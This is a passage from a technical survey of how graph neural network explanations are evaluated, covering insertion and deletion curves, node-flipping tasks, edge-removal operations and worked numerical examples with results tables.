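$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{ins}} = v(\varnothing) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u\neq\varnothing}\left(n-\mathrm{last}(u)+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\Delta_u, \qquad \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{del}} = v(\varnothing) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u\neq\varnothing}\left(\mathrm{first}(u)-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\Delta_u$$

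where $\mathrm{first}(u)$ and $\mathrm{last}(u)$ are the ranks of the group's highest- and lowest-ranked members. An interaction enters the insertion curve when its last member arrives and leaves the deletion curve when its first member goes. The ranks of the members in between don't affect that interaction's contribution to either area.

This can also penalize an explainer that is accurate by its own definition. Shapley values, which SubgraphX approximates, divide each interaction equally among its members. Hama and colleagues construct a case with three units that add 3, 2 and 1 when alone, and an interaction of −1.5 between the first two. The Shapley values are then 2.25, 1.25 and 1, which keep the units in their original order. But after the first unit is inserted, the second adds only 0.5 and the third adds 1, so the order 1, 3, 2 has the larger insertion area. Hama and colleagues don't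 consider either measure wrong, since the two weight interactions differently.

Units that work only together are easy to find in real data. Schnake and colleagues give the sentence "That was not bad", where LRP scored both "not" and "bad" highly although neither word had much effect on the classifier without the other. In graphs, the obvious case is a ring or other motif that counts only when complete. Hexylbenzene has a benzene ring with a chain of six more carbons, so it has twelve carbon atoms to rank if the tester leaves out the hydrogens. Suppose a network's output is 1.0 when the ring is complete and 0.1 otherwise. (A trained network might well respond to part of a ring, and removing an atom from a graph raises problems of its own.)

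Ranking the six ring atoms first gives a deletion AUC of 0.1375 and an insertion AUC of 0.5875, both the best possible. Ranking one ring atom first, then the chain, then the other five ring atoms gives the same deletion AUC, because removing one atom breaks the ring. But the insertion AUC falls to 0.1375, the worst possible. An explainer can therefore get the best deletion AUC after identifying only one of the six atoms that matter.

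Biphenyl, two benzene rings joined by a bond, also has twelve carbons. Either ring is enough for the label, but each ring has to be complete. Here no ranking is best on both curves:

- Ranking one whole ring first gives the best possible insertion AUC, 0.5875. The deletion AUC is also 0.5875, which is poor, because the other ring stays intact for six steps.
- Ranking one atom from each ring first, followed by the rest of one ring, gives the best possible deletion AUC, 0.2125. The insertion AUC falls to 0.5125.

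The second ranking starts with two separate atoms that no chemist would offer as an explanation, but removing atoms in that order destroys the prediction fastest.

These examples also show that raw areas are hard to compare between models. In the four-unit table, the ranking $a,b,c,d$ is perfect for both models, but its deletion AUC is twice as high for the first model. Hama and colleagues also derive the average area over random rankings. For insertion, this average is 0.7375 when either unit is enough, which is higher than the 0.6625 that a perfect ranking gets when both are necessary.

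### Insertion minus deletion

Møller and colleagues report a single score, insertion AUC minus deletion AUC, which is high for a good ranking. For the three rankings in the four-unit table, it is 0.45, 0.225 and 0 under both models. It therefore separates rankings that would tie on either curve alone, however the two relevant units interact.

The difference between the insertion and deletion AUCs also has a natural zero, which neither area has on its own. Reversing a random ranking gives another random ranking, so by the reversal identity the two AUCs have the same average over random rankings, and their difference averages zero. Hama and colleagues prove the equivalent result for their own version of the areas, whatever interactions the model contains.

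Random rankings average a difference of zero only if both curves use the same replacement values. For a photograph of an albatross, Hama and colleagues ranked the pixels with a smoothed form of Integrated Gradients and computed both areas with several replacement values. With black for both curves, the insertion AUC was 0.201 and the deletion AUC 0.270, a difference of −0.069, slightly below the random average. With a blur for both, the difference was −0.241. But RISE's combination, a blur for insertion and black for deletion, gives the same ranking a difference of 0.740 − 0.270 = 0.470. This is a single image, but it shows that a high combined score can come largely from the choice of replacement values.

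Subtraction also discards information. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* constructs a four-feature model on which single-cutoff tests disagree about three explanations. Dividing its outputs by 20, so that they lie between 0 and 1, and working out the full curves gives these areas:

| Ranking of the features | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | Insertion minus deletion |
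|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.3750 | 0.3000 | 0.075 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 0.4125 | 0.3625 | 0.050 |
| 2, 3, 1, 4 | 0.4500 | 0.4000 | 0.050 |

The two curves rank the explanations in opposite orders. The combined score ranks the first one highest and the other two equal, although those two differ on both curves. Readers need the two areas separately to tell whether an explanation is better at sustaining a prediction or at destroying it.

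### Estimating the area from a sample of steps

RISE limits the number of model runs by moving pixels in batches. Møller and colleagues instead draw $m$ of the $n$ step numbers at random, without repeats, and average the insertion curve at those steps alone:

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{AUC}}_{\mathrm{ins}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k \in J} v(T_k)$$

where $J$ is the set of sampled steps. On average over draws, this equals the mean over all $n$ steps. They bound the error with an inequality for sampling without replacement. In its usual form, with $R$ for the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values, it is

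$$P\left(\left|\widetilde{\mathrm{AUC}}_{\mathrm{ins}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{ins}}\right| > t\right) \le 2\exp\left(\frac{-2mt^2}{(1-f)R^2}\right), \qquad f = \frac{m-1}{n}$$

Their paper prints $R$ where the bound here has $R^2$. The square is needed because multiplying all the outputs and the tolerance $t$ by ten doesn't change the sampling problem, so it shouldn't change the bound. For probabilities the slip is harmless, since $R$ is at most 1 and the printed bound is only looser than necessary. For logits, whose range can be much wider, the printed bound is too optimistic.

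For an image with 50,176 pixels and $R = 1$, the bound allows a 27 per cent chance that an estimate from 100 samples is off by more than 0.1. Guaranteeing an error below 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 730 samples.

Evenly spaced steps usually give a more accurate estimate. If the curve only falls or only rises, the trapezoid rule with 224 equal batches takes 225 runs of the model and is off by at most $R/448$, or about 0.002. Random steps are more useful for training an explainer on the area, where a rough but unbiased estimate from a few runs is enough. Neither shortcut is necessary for a molecule with 20 bonds, since its whole insertion curve takes only 21 runs.

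## Adding and removing nodes

The simplest way to draw these curves for a graph is to rank its nodes, as RISE ranked pixels. Schnake and colleagues did this in 2020 to test GNN-LRP, their method for explaining predictions by scoring walks through the graph. They named the procedure node-flipping, after pixel-flipping. A graph neural network accepts graphs of any size, so a tester can remove a node without replacing it.

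### What a node takes with it

Deleting an atom from a molecule removes its row of the feature matrix, every bond that ends at the atom, and the atom's contribution to the readout, so a single step of the curve changes the input in several ways.

The lost edges can matter more than the lost features. In the synthetic graphs that Schnake and colleagues used, every node has the same feature, the number 1, so the network can learn only from the edges. Its first layer essentially counts each node's neighbours.

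Well-connected nodes also take more edges with them. In *A Bochner Weitzenböck Decomposition for Cellular Sheaf Laplacians* (2026), deleting the best-connected 30 per cent of the nodes in the training pool removed 51.6 per cent of the graph's edges. Deleting the top 30 per cent of the pool by a different score removed 39.4 per cent. The larger loss of edges did no more damage, though: the average cost in performance was 5.77 per cent, against 7.08 per cent for the other score. (The effect of losing an edge also depends on how the tester removes it, as Di Mauro and colleagues found for edges on their own.)

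Deleting a node can change the output through the readout, even when the node has no neighbours. Suppose three nodes have final states of 3, 2 and 1, and the readout averages them to get 2. Deleting the third node raises the average to 2.5. If the tester instead sets its state to zero but still counts it, the average falls to 1.67. The same ranking can therefore give a rising or a falling curve, depending on whether the average still counts removed nodes.

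### The activation and pruning tasks

Schnake and colleagues defined two tasks. The activation task starts with an empty graph and adds nodes so that the output rises as fast as possible. This produces an insertion curve, with the empty graph in place of the blurred image, and a larger area under it is better.

The pruning task starts with the complete graph and tries to change the output as little as possible, so it removes the least relevant nodes first, unlike RISE's deletion curve, which starts with the most relevant. The pruning curve plots the absolute difference between the current and original outputs, and a smaller area under the curve is better.

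Removing the least relevant nodes first produces the same partial graphs as adding the most relevant first, by the reversal identity. The two tasks therefore overlap heavily, but are not identical, because an output that rises above its original value improves the activation score and worsens the pruning score. Schnake and colleagues also build a separate node order for each task.

Neither task tests whether the prediction fails without the top-ranked nodes. If either of two nitro groups is enough for the network to predict mutagenicity, an explainer can rank one at the top and the other at the bottom and still do well on both tasks. As with the redundant units in the four-unit models, only deleting from the top of the ranking down, as RISE does, would show that the explainer missed the second group.

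### Building a node order from other scores

Many graph explainers score edges or walks, so the tester has to convert their scores into an order of nodes. Schnake and colleagues do this by estimating the relevance $R(S)$ of any set of nodes $S$:

- For node scores, $R(S)$ is the sum of the scores of the nodes in $S$.
- For edge scores, it is the sum over edges with both ends in $S$.
- For walk scores, it is the sum over walks that never leave $S$.

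They then choose one node at a time. With $N$ for the set of all nodes, the rules for the next node are

$$\text{activation: add } \arg\max_{u \notin S} R(S \cup \{u\}), \qquad \text{pruning: remove } \arg\min_{u \in S} \big|R(N) - R(S \setminus \{u\})\big|$$

These rules are greedy, meaning each takes the best next step without looking further ahead. Trying every order is feasible only for the smallest graphs.

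For node scores, the activation rule sorts the nodes from highest to lowest. The pruning rule does not always reverse that order. With scores of 6, 3, 2 and −4, it removes the node scoring 2 first and then the one scoring −4, because the two removals partly cancel. Sorting by absolute value would remove the node scoring 3 before the one scoring −4.

When edge scores are converted to a node order, the result depends on their values as well as their ranking. Adding a positive constant to every edge score raises $R(S)$ most for sets with many edges, which can move well-connected nodes up the order. The activation rule cannot compare nodes at its first step unless the explainer scores self-loops, because a single node contains no other edges. The synthetic networks connect each node to itself.

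Walk scores can record that two nodes matter together, but the greedy activation rule may not be able to use this information. Suppose a graph has four nodes, $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$. Walks that stay at $p$ have a total relevance of 0.2, walks that stay at $s$ have 0.1, and walks between $q$ and $r$ have 0.7. Walks that stay at $q$ or at $r$ have none. The rule picks $p$ first and $s$ second because adding $q$ or $r$ alone gains nothing, so it adds $q$ and $r$ last even though the pair has most of the relevance.

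If the network's output equals $R(S)$ exactly, this order gives outputs of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 1.0, an average of 0.45. Starting with $q$ and $r$ gives 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.65. The explainer identified the pair correctly, but the greedy rule added it last. Schnake and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may understate explainers like GNN-LRP for this reason.

One remedy is to replace the greedy choice at regular intervals with a coarser one, based on each node's own marginal score. If $q$ and $r$ each get half of their joint relevance, they score 0.35 and rank above $p$. The pruning rule doesn't have this problem in this example. It removes $s$ and $p$ first, because removing either $q$ or $r$ would lower the relevance by 0.7.

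*Towards Symbolic XAI* (Schnake et al.) gives some theoretical support for summing walks in this way. It treats $R(S)$ as an estimate of the output on a partial input and calculates the interactions that this estimate implies. The interaction for a group of nodes is exactly the total relevance of the walks that visit every node in the group and no others.

In *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023) give each edge the score of the most relevant walk that passes through it, instead of summing. The choice of conversion may therefore change an explainer's result on a curve even if its original scores stay the same.

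The greedy procedure is also slow for walk scores. It needs 325 subgraph scores to order the nodes of a 25-node graph, and the number of walks grows exponentially with the network's depth. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, found that scoring a single five-node subgraph in a seven-layer network took 142 seconds when they listed the walks. Their faster method, which adds up the relevance layer by layer, took about 10 milliseconds.

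### The area under the flipping curve

Schnake and colleagues summarise each curve by the area under the flipping curve (AUFC), which they define as the mean of the plotted values. These values are outputs for activation and absolute changes in output for pruning.

The experiments used four networks. Synth-GIN is a two-layer GIN that classifies 20-node graphs by how they grew. In one class, new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many neighbours, and in the other the connections are more evenly spread. Sentiment-GCN classifies sentences from film reviews by sentiment, using grammatical trees with words as nodes. SchNet is used here to predict a molecule's dipole moment. VGG-16 is an image classifier, treated here as a graph whose nodes are positions on a 14-by-14 grid. Node-level LRP in the table is a simpler version of LRP that scores single nodes.

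| Network | Task | Node-level LRP | GNNExplainer | GNN-LRP | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth-GIN | Activation (high is good) | 3.60 | 3.81 | 3.92 | 1.39 |
| Synth-GIN | Pruning (low is good) | 3.20 | 3.05 | 2.85 | 4.89 |
| Sentiment-GCN | Activation (high is good) | 19.58 | 20.23 | 20.05 | 15.27 |
| Sentiment-GCN | Pruning (low is good) | 21.16 | 20.37 | 20.12 | 22.89 |
| SchNet, dipole moment | Activation (high is good) | 0.87 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 0.38 |
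| SchNet, dipole moment | Pruning (low is good) | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| VGG-16 | Activation (high is good) | 13.18 | – | 14.04 | 7.90 |
| VGG-16 | Pruning (low is good) | 6.67 | – | 6.05 | 11.47 |

The outputs have different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. Comparing each score with the random column shows how much of it comes from the ranking. On Synth-GIN, GNN-LRP's activation area is 2.53 above random and GNNExplainer's is 2.42 above, so the two explainers are much closer to each other than to a random order. On Sentiment-GCN, a random order gets three-quarters of the best activation score, and the best pruning score is only 12 per cent lower than the random one.

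Schnake and colleagues conclude that GNN-LRP is systematically the best method in their benchmark, which is nearly right, but GNNExplainer leads on activation for Sentiment-GCN, by 20.23 to 20.05. The tables give no measure of spread, so we can't easily tell whether that gap, or GNN-LRP's equally narrow leads elsewhere, would hold if the experiment were repeated. Schnake and colleagues also developed GNN-LRP, just as the designers of the image tests had developed the explainers that came out ahead there, LRP and RISE.

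On a third type of synthetic network, which uses spectral filters, node scores from Input×Gradient did worse than a random order. Their activation area was −0.87, against 0.04 for random, and their pruning area was 4.35, against 3.77.

### AUAC and AUPC

Xiong and colleagues later gave the two areas separate names, the area under the activation curve (AUAC) and the area under the pruning curve (AUPC). For a graph with $M$ nodes,

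$$\mathrm{AUAC} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f(\{u_1,\dots,u_i\}), \qquad \mathrm{AUPC} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big|f(N\setminus\{w_1,\dots,w_i\}) - f(N)\big|$$

where $u_i$ is the $i$-th node added, $w_i$ is the $i$-th node removed, and $f$ is the output for the correct label. RISE instead follows the class that the model predicted. If the model is wrong, the two conventions track different classes.

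If the pruning order is the reverse of the activation order and the output never exceeds its original value, one area determines the other:

$$\mathrm{AUPC} = f(N) - \mathrm{AUAC} + \frac{f(N)-f(\varnothing)}{M}$$

In the four-node example, the order that starts with $q$ and $r$ has an AUAC of 0.65, and the reverse order has an AUPC of 0.60. A good AUPC then adds no evidence beyond a good AUAC.

Xiong and colleagues want an important subgraph to meet two conditions: the model gives almost the same prediction from the subgraph alone, and a very different prediction when the subgraph is removed. They associate the pruning task with the second condition, but the task applies that condition only to low-ranked nodes, by checking that removing them makes little difference. It removes the high-ranked nodes only after most of the graph is gone.

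They also changed how the explainer scores a subgraph. GNN-LRP's original sum includes only walks that stay inside the subgraph. The new version includes every walk that visits the subgraph, but multiplies its relevance by a discount $\alpha$ for each layer at which the walk is outside. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a walk that is outside at two layers counts for a quarter of its relevance, and $\alpha = 0$ gives the original sum.

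On BA-2Motifs, where they compared the node order with the attached shape, the best discount $\alpha$ was close to zero. On the 188-molecule version of MUTAG and on a set of film-review sentences, a larger value sometimes improved the AUAC or AUPC. Their method beat GNNExplainer and two gradient-based explainers in six of eight comparisons, with the two classes plotted separately. This count assumes the best $\alpha$ for each method, so the advantage may be smaller for a user who has to fix $\alpha$ in advance. They left a procedure for choosing $\alpha$ to future work.

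*XAI for Transformers* (2022) applied the same tasks to graph transformers, which pass information between nodes by attention. Its pruning test removes nodes in order of absolute score and averages the squared change in the output, so large changes count for more. On BACE, a dataset of molecules that may or may not bind to a particular enzyme, Input×Gradient did better than the random order on activation (0.646 against 0.624, higher is better) but worse on pruning (2.06 against 1.95, lower is better). The paper's own version of LRP was best on both, at 0.707 and 1.61.

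Since random scores vary so much between networks, it makes sense to include them in the score itself. *Evaluating Link Prediction Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) does this for insertion and deletion curves. Its deletion score is

$$\frac{A_-}{L} - \frac{A_+}{U}$$

where $A_-$ is the area by which the explainer's curve runs below the random curve, and $L$ is the whole area below the random curve. $A_+$ and $U$ are the corresponding areas above it. A score of 1 is the best possible, 0 means no better than random, and a negative score means worse.

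### Deleting the neighbours of one node

When a network classifies a single node, that node has to stay in the graph, and the question is which of its neighbours mattered. Llorente, Fawzy and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, rank the neighbours and delete them in steps of 10 per cent. "Neighbours" here includes nodes two edges away, because the networks have two layers. The loyalty after deleting $k$ per cent of them is

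$$\ell_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat y_i^{(k)} = \hat y_i\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of classified nodes, $\hat y_i$ is the original prediction for node $i$, and $\hat y_i^{(k)}$ is the prediction after the deletions. Loyalty is thus the share of nodes that keep their predicted class. The comparison is with the original prediction, not the true label, so nodes that the model misclassified count as well.

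Loyalty removes the most important neighbours first, as RISE's deletion curve does, and a low area is good. Inverse loyalty removes the least important first, and a high area is good. Llorente and colleagues added the second curve because the first says little about neighbours that go late, when most of the others are already missing. The following results are for a GCN on Cora, a citation network:

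| Self-loops | Explainer | Loyalty AUC (low is good) | Inverse loyalty AUC (high is good) | Loyalty once all scored neighbours are gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Saliency map | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Yes | GNNExplainer | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Yes | PGExplainer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| No | Saliency map | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| No | GNNExplainer | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| No | PGExplainer | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.17 |

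A saliency map scores each neighbour by the average size of the gradients for its features. PGExplainer scores edges, so Llorente and colleagues give each edge's score to the node that sends the message.

With self-loops, 73 per cent of nodes keep their class even with no neighbours, since the network still has the node's own features. Explainers' scores therefore can't differ much, so Llorente and colleagues also measure the average absolute change in the probability of the original class, which can show that the network has become less confident even when the class stays the same. They conclude that gradient-based explainers do better than GNNExplainer on these versions. For networks with self-loops, their tables support this only when the least important neighbours go first, where saliency maps win in all six combinations of dataset and network. When the most important go first, GNNExplainer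 wins in five and ties in one.

PGExplainer's two areas are equal in the network with self-loops, so its ranking did no better than its own reverse. Without self-loops, its ranking did worse than its reverse. Its inverse loyalty area is lower than its loyalty area, which means that deleting the neighbours it ranked lowest changed the predictions sooner. Its loyalty area of 0.76 is still second best, mainly because it gives every neighbour a score, so its curve falls to 0.17, while the other two level off at 0.61. The conversion from edges to nodes may be partly responsible for the poor ranking.

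The other two explainers level off because they give some influential neighbours a score of zero, and the test deletes only neighbours with non-zero scores. Llorente and colleagues explain how this can happen in a two-layer network without self-loops. Suppose node $j$ connects only to the classified node $i$. The features of $j$ reach $i$ in the first layer, but $i$ has no self-loop to carry them through the second, so they don't affect its final state and their gradient is zero. Node $i$ also sends its own features to $j$ in the first layer and gets them back in the second. Deleting $j$ cuts this route and can change the prediction, even though the features of $j$ don't affect it.

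## Removing and restoring edges

Deleting a node also removes its features and all its edges, so a curve over nodes can't show which of these mattered. To draw an edge curve, the tester keeps the nodes and removes only edges. There are two ways to remove an edge from a graph neural network, and they can give the same ranking different scores.

### The deletion curve for edges

Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki (2021), in *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, removed the five highest-scoring edges one at a time and added up the fall in the network's output:

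$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{edge}} = d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + d_4 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_5$$

Here $d_k$ is how far the output has dropped from its original value after $k$ removals. The trapezoid rule gives the last drop half weight. The area measures drops under deletion, so a higher value is better. The formula doesn't divide by the number of steps, so its maximum is 4.5 when the output is a probability.

Five edges may be most of one node's neighbourhood and a tiny part of another's, so later tests usually remove a fraction of the edges. The procedure is then:

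1. Run the network on the complete graph, fix the class to be explained, and record its output.
2. List the edges whose messages can reach the target.
3. Sort these edges from highest score to lowest.
4. Remove the next fraction of the list (10 per cent, say), keep the earlier removals in force, run the network again, and record the output for the same class.
5. Repeat up to the largest fraction in the test, and compute the area under the outputs or under their drop from the original.

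The second step matters most in large graphs. Cora has over 5,000 edges, but a two-layer network's classification of one paper depends on only a few of them. If the tester ranked all the edges, removing or restoring most of them would leave the output unchanged. For a predicted link, Nerini and colleagues combine the computation graphs of the two end nodes. For a prediction about a whole graph, the tester keeps every edge on the list.

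A GCN's coefficients depend on node degrees, so running it on only the computation graph can change them. Suppose a one-layer GCN classifies a node with three neighbours, one of which has ten other neighbours. Messages from those ten never reach the target, but their edges count towards the neighbour's degree, so its message has a coefficient of 0.14. If the tester runs the network on only the computation graph, the ten edges disappear and the coefficient rises to 0.35. It is safer to keep the full graph and restrict only the list of edges to remove.

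Nerini and colleagues stop removing edges when the predicted class changes, or after 100 removals. They then compare the curve with curves for random orders of the same edges. Their score, pertinence, is the share of steps at which the explainer's order gives a strictly lower output than a random order. For node classification with two-layer GCNs and GATs, Integrated Gradients averaged 0.87, GNNExplainer 0.54 and GraphMask 0.43. GraphMask's score doesn't necessarily mean it did worse than chance, because ties count against it. Pertinence also ignores how much lower the output is, so an order that keeps it only 0.001 lower at every step gets a perfect score.

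Edges can count against a prediction too. *Evaluating Link Prediction Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* has a toy example in which a network predicts a link between nodes $a$ and $b$ from the cosine similarity of their final states. Node $a$ has three neighbours. The features of $x$ pull $a$ towards $b$, those of $y$ push it away, and those of $z$ do neither. The state of $a$ is its own features plus the average of its neighbours' features. Ranking the edges in the order $x$, $z$, $y$ and working out the curves gives:

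| Curve | Start | 1 edge | 2 edges | 3 edges | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.707 | 0.514 | 0.316 | 0.707 | 0.51 |
| Insertion | 0.707 | 0.949 | 0.857 | 0.707 | 0.84 |

The model happens to give the same output for the graph with all its edges and the graph with none, so a tester who looked only at the ends of the curves would conclude that the edges don't matter. Integrated Gradients gives the edge to $y$ a negative score. GNNExplainer's mask has no negative values, so it can't represent that edge as evidence against the link.

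### The blank graph

An insertion curve starts from a blank graph, and researchers have used two kinds. *Evaluating Link Prediction Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* keeps all the nodes and removes the edges. Each isolated node still passes its own features through every layer and into the readout. A molecule becomes a set of unconnected atoms, and a network might recognise many mutagenic molecules just from their nitrogen and oxygen counts. The insertion curve would then start high, and restoring the edges would raise it only a little.

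Something like this happened on Cora. For a GIN, Integrated Gradients had a median edge-insertion score of 0.72, on the scale where 0 is random and 1 is the best possible. For a variational graph auto-encoder, which predicted links about as well, every explainer scored much lower, and Integrated Gradients did almost no better than a random order. This is probably because the auto-encoder relied mainly on node features. A score near zero may therefore mean that the network made little use of the edges, not that the explainer ranked them badly.

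The other kind of blank graph has no nodes, so adding an edge also adds its two end nodes. *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses this version. For one molecule in the paper, a GIN gave a 0.72 probability of mutagenicity with a single nitrogen–oxygen bond and 0.95 with a second one added. A nitrogen–carbon bond gave only 0.31, or 0.35 together with a carbon–carbon bond. The 0.72 includes the effect of adding the nitrogen and oxygen atoms. If all the atoms had been there from the start, adding the bond would only have connected two of them.

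A graph without edges may also be a poor counterpart to a black image. In *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) tested attributions by how well they predicted the change in a GCN's output after random changes to the edge weights. On Cora, Integrated Gradients had a mean squared error of 0.21 with an all-zero adjacency matrix as its baseline, and 0.004 with a random one. They guess that the empty graph is too far from any meaningful input. Moving from black to a photograph gradually brightens the picture, but nothing similar happens as edge weights rise from zero. The experiment tested an explainer's baseline, but an insertion curve that keeps the nodes starts from the same empty graph.

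Insertion only restores edges that were in the original graph, so it can't show that a prediction depends on the absence of an edge. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) gives the example of a network that predicts whether two drugs, A and B, are safe together. If the graph also had an interaction between A and a third drug, C, the network might predict a harmful reaction. A patient who already takes C would want to know this, but a ranking of existing edges can't include the edge between A and C.

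Counterfactual explainers, which look for the smallest change that would alter a prediction, can add edges that the graph lacks, but this gives them far more changes to search through than removing edges alone. A graph in BA-2Motifs has 25 nodes and about 25 edges, so there are about 25 edges to remove and about 275 to add.

### Accuracy over kept fractions

Wang, Wu and colleagues also use an insertion-type curve, which plots how often the network's prediction survives when it sees only the highest-ranked edges:

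$$\mathrm{ACC}(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{G}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(f(G_K) = f(G)\big)\Big], \qquad K = \lceil \mu\,|G| \rceil$$

Here $f$ gives the predicted class, $|G|$ is the number of edges, and $G_K$ contains the top $K$ edges with their end nodes. As with loyalty, accuracy is measured against the network's original prediction, not the true label. ACC-AUC is the area under the curve of this accuracy at $\mu = 0.1, 0.2, \dots, 1.0$, and higher values are better. Every curve ends at 1 because at $\mu = 1$ the network receives the complete graph.

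Their own explainer, RC-Explainer, ranks edges one at a time, scoring each candidate by what it adds to the edges already chosen. They tested it on molecules, Reddit discussion networks, and graphs of the objects in photographs (Visual Genome).

| Dataset | ACC-AUC, RC-Explainer | ACC-AUC, best other explainer | Accuracy at 10%, RC-Explainer | Accuracy at 10%, best other explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
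| Mutagenicity | 0.964 | 0.899 | 0.986 | 0.868 |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 0.521 | 0.439 | 0.472 | 0.300 |
| Visual Genome | 0.901 | 0.917 | 0.976 | 0.894 |

(The paper's running text gives 0.901 as the Reddit score, but in its table that number belongs to Visual Genome.)

On Visual Genome, RC-Explainer's area is well below its accuracy at 10 per cent, so adding more edges must have made some predictions worse. In one street scene, it first chose an edge linking a light to the road, which almost recovered the prediction. The next edges it chose were redundant and unconnected to the first, and Wang, Wu and colleagues suspect that the resulting graph was too unlike a real one. RC-Explainer is ahead by 0.08 on accuracy at 10 per cent, but that measure doesn't show this problem.

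ACC-AUC is coarser than RISE's insertion AUC because, with two classes, it doesn't distinguish a probability of 0.51 from one of 0.99. The results also include no random ranking, which matters for Mutagenicity because a network that classified nearly every fragment as mutagenic would match many of its original predictions however the edges were ranked. RC-Explainer also has an advantage because its training reward is close to what ACC-AUC measures. The reward is one point higher when the partial graph keeps the original prediction and one point lower when it doesn't.

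### Two ways to remove an edge

Di Mauro and colleagues point out that "removing an edge" can mean two operations. In structural deletion, the tester takes the edge out of the graph, and the network recomputes everything that depends on the edge set, such as degrees and attention weights. In message suppression, the tester leaves the edge in the graph but sets the message along it to zero, and all other coefficients keep their original values.

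Suppose a node receives the messages 6, 3 and 0 and averages them, giving 3. Structural deletion of the arc that carries the 6 leaves 3 and 0, which average 1.5. Suppression leaves 0, 3 and 0, which average 1. If the node added its messages instead, the total would fall from 9 to 3 either way.

Whether an edge matters can even depend on which operation is used. Structurally deleting the arc that carries the 3 keeps the average at 3, while suppressing it lowers the average to 2. Deleting the arc that carries the 0 raises the average to 4.5 because the 0 is no longer counted, while suppressing it has no effect because its message was already zero.

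The choice also affects whether the effects of single edges add up. Suppressing the 6 lowers the average by 2, suppressing the 3 lowers it by 1, and suppressing both lowers it by 3. With structural deletion, the same removals lower it by 1.5, 0 and 3. Wang, Yao and colleagues argue that a GCN's output is locally linear in its edges only if the network has a single layer. The degree normalisation must also stay fixed, as it does under suppression. Structural deletion breaks additivity even with one averaging layer, so no single ranking is guaranteed to be best for both curves.

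Software for explaining graph networks uses both operations, and it isn't always obvious which one a given method uses. *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) multiplies messages by a mask but computes degrees on the unmasked graph, so closing the mask completely amounts to suppression. *RAW-Explainer* (2025) also scales the messages, but when averaging them it divides by the effective number of neighbours. With values of 6, 3 and 0, closing the mask on the 6 would therefore give 1.5, the same result as structural removal.

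*COMBINEX* (2025) offers a proof that, in a layer that divides by each node's degree, setting an edge's weight to zero is equivalent to removing the edge. The proof shows only that the neighbour's features drop out of the sum. The degree must also change as it would if the edge were removed, which happens if the software computes it from the new weights but not if it uses the unchanged list of edges.

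### When the two operations agree

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that structural deletion and suppression give identical outputs if every layer meets two conditions:

- **Zero messages change nothing.** Adding a message of zero to the others must leave the aggregate as it was. A sum meets this condition. An average doesn't, because the zero still counts in the divisor.
- **Coefficients don't depend on the edge set.** Removing some edges must not change the weight on any message that remains.

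The proof goes layer by layer. Both operations start with the same node features, so the surviving messages are the same in the first layer. By the second condition, they also have the same weights. The only difference is that suppression adds zeros, which have no effect by the first condition. Every node therefore enters the second layer in the same state, and the argument repeats. For the outputs to match, the readout must also depend only on the final node states, and the tester must not remove any nodes. The hard selection in *GInX-Eval* (2023), for instance, reduces the number of nodes along with the edges, which can change the readout even when both conditions hold.

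A GIN adds its messages with a coefficient of 1 each, so it meets both conditions. A GCN also adds its messages, but its coefficients depend on node degrees. In the nitro group, for example, deleting one of the bonds to oxygen raises the coefficient on the other oxygen's message to the nitrogen from 0.35 to 0.41, and the coefficient on the ring carbon's message from 0.25 to 0.29. Suppression leaves both coefficients unchanged.

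In a GATv2, the weights on a node's incoming messages sum to 1. If three messages have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the first arc and recomputing the softmax raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. Suppressing the first arc instead replaces its message with zero but keeps its weight of 0.5, so the other two weights stay at 0.3 and 0.2.

When the aggregator is a sum, the gap between the two operations at the first layer comes entirely from the surviving messages:

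$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v)\in E\setminus U} \big[c_{uv}(E\setminus U) - c_{uv}(E)\big]\,\psi_{uv}$$

where $U$ is the set of removed arcs and $\psi_{uv}$ is the message from $u$ to $v$. The average of 6, 3 and 0 fits this formula if we write it as a sum with coefficients of 1/3. Deleting the 6 raises the other coefficients to 1/2, so the gap is $(1/2 - 1/3)\times 3 = 0.5$, the difference between 1.5 and 1. A larger change in the coefficients doesn't always produce a larger gap, because positive and negative messages can cancel.

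Di Mauro and colleagues tried every possible set of removals on a small irregular graph, using untrained networks, to see how large the gap can get. GraphSAGE, another architecture, can either add or average its messages.

| Network | Zero messages change nothing | Coefficients independent of the edge set | Largest gap in a logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | Yes | Yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE, sum | Yes | Yes | 0.000 |
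| GCN | Yes | No | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | Yes | No | 0.715 |
| GraphSAGE, average | No | Yes | 0.410 |

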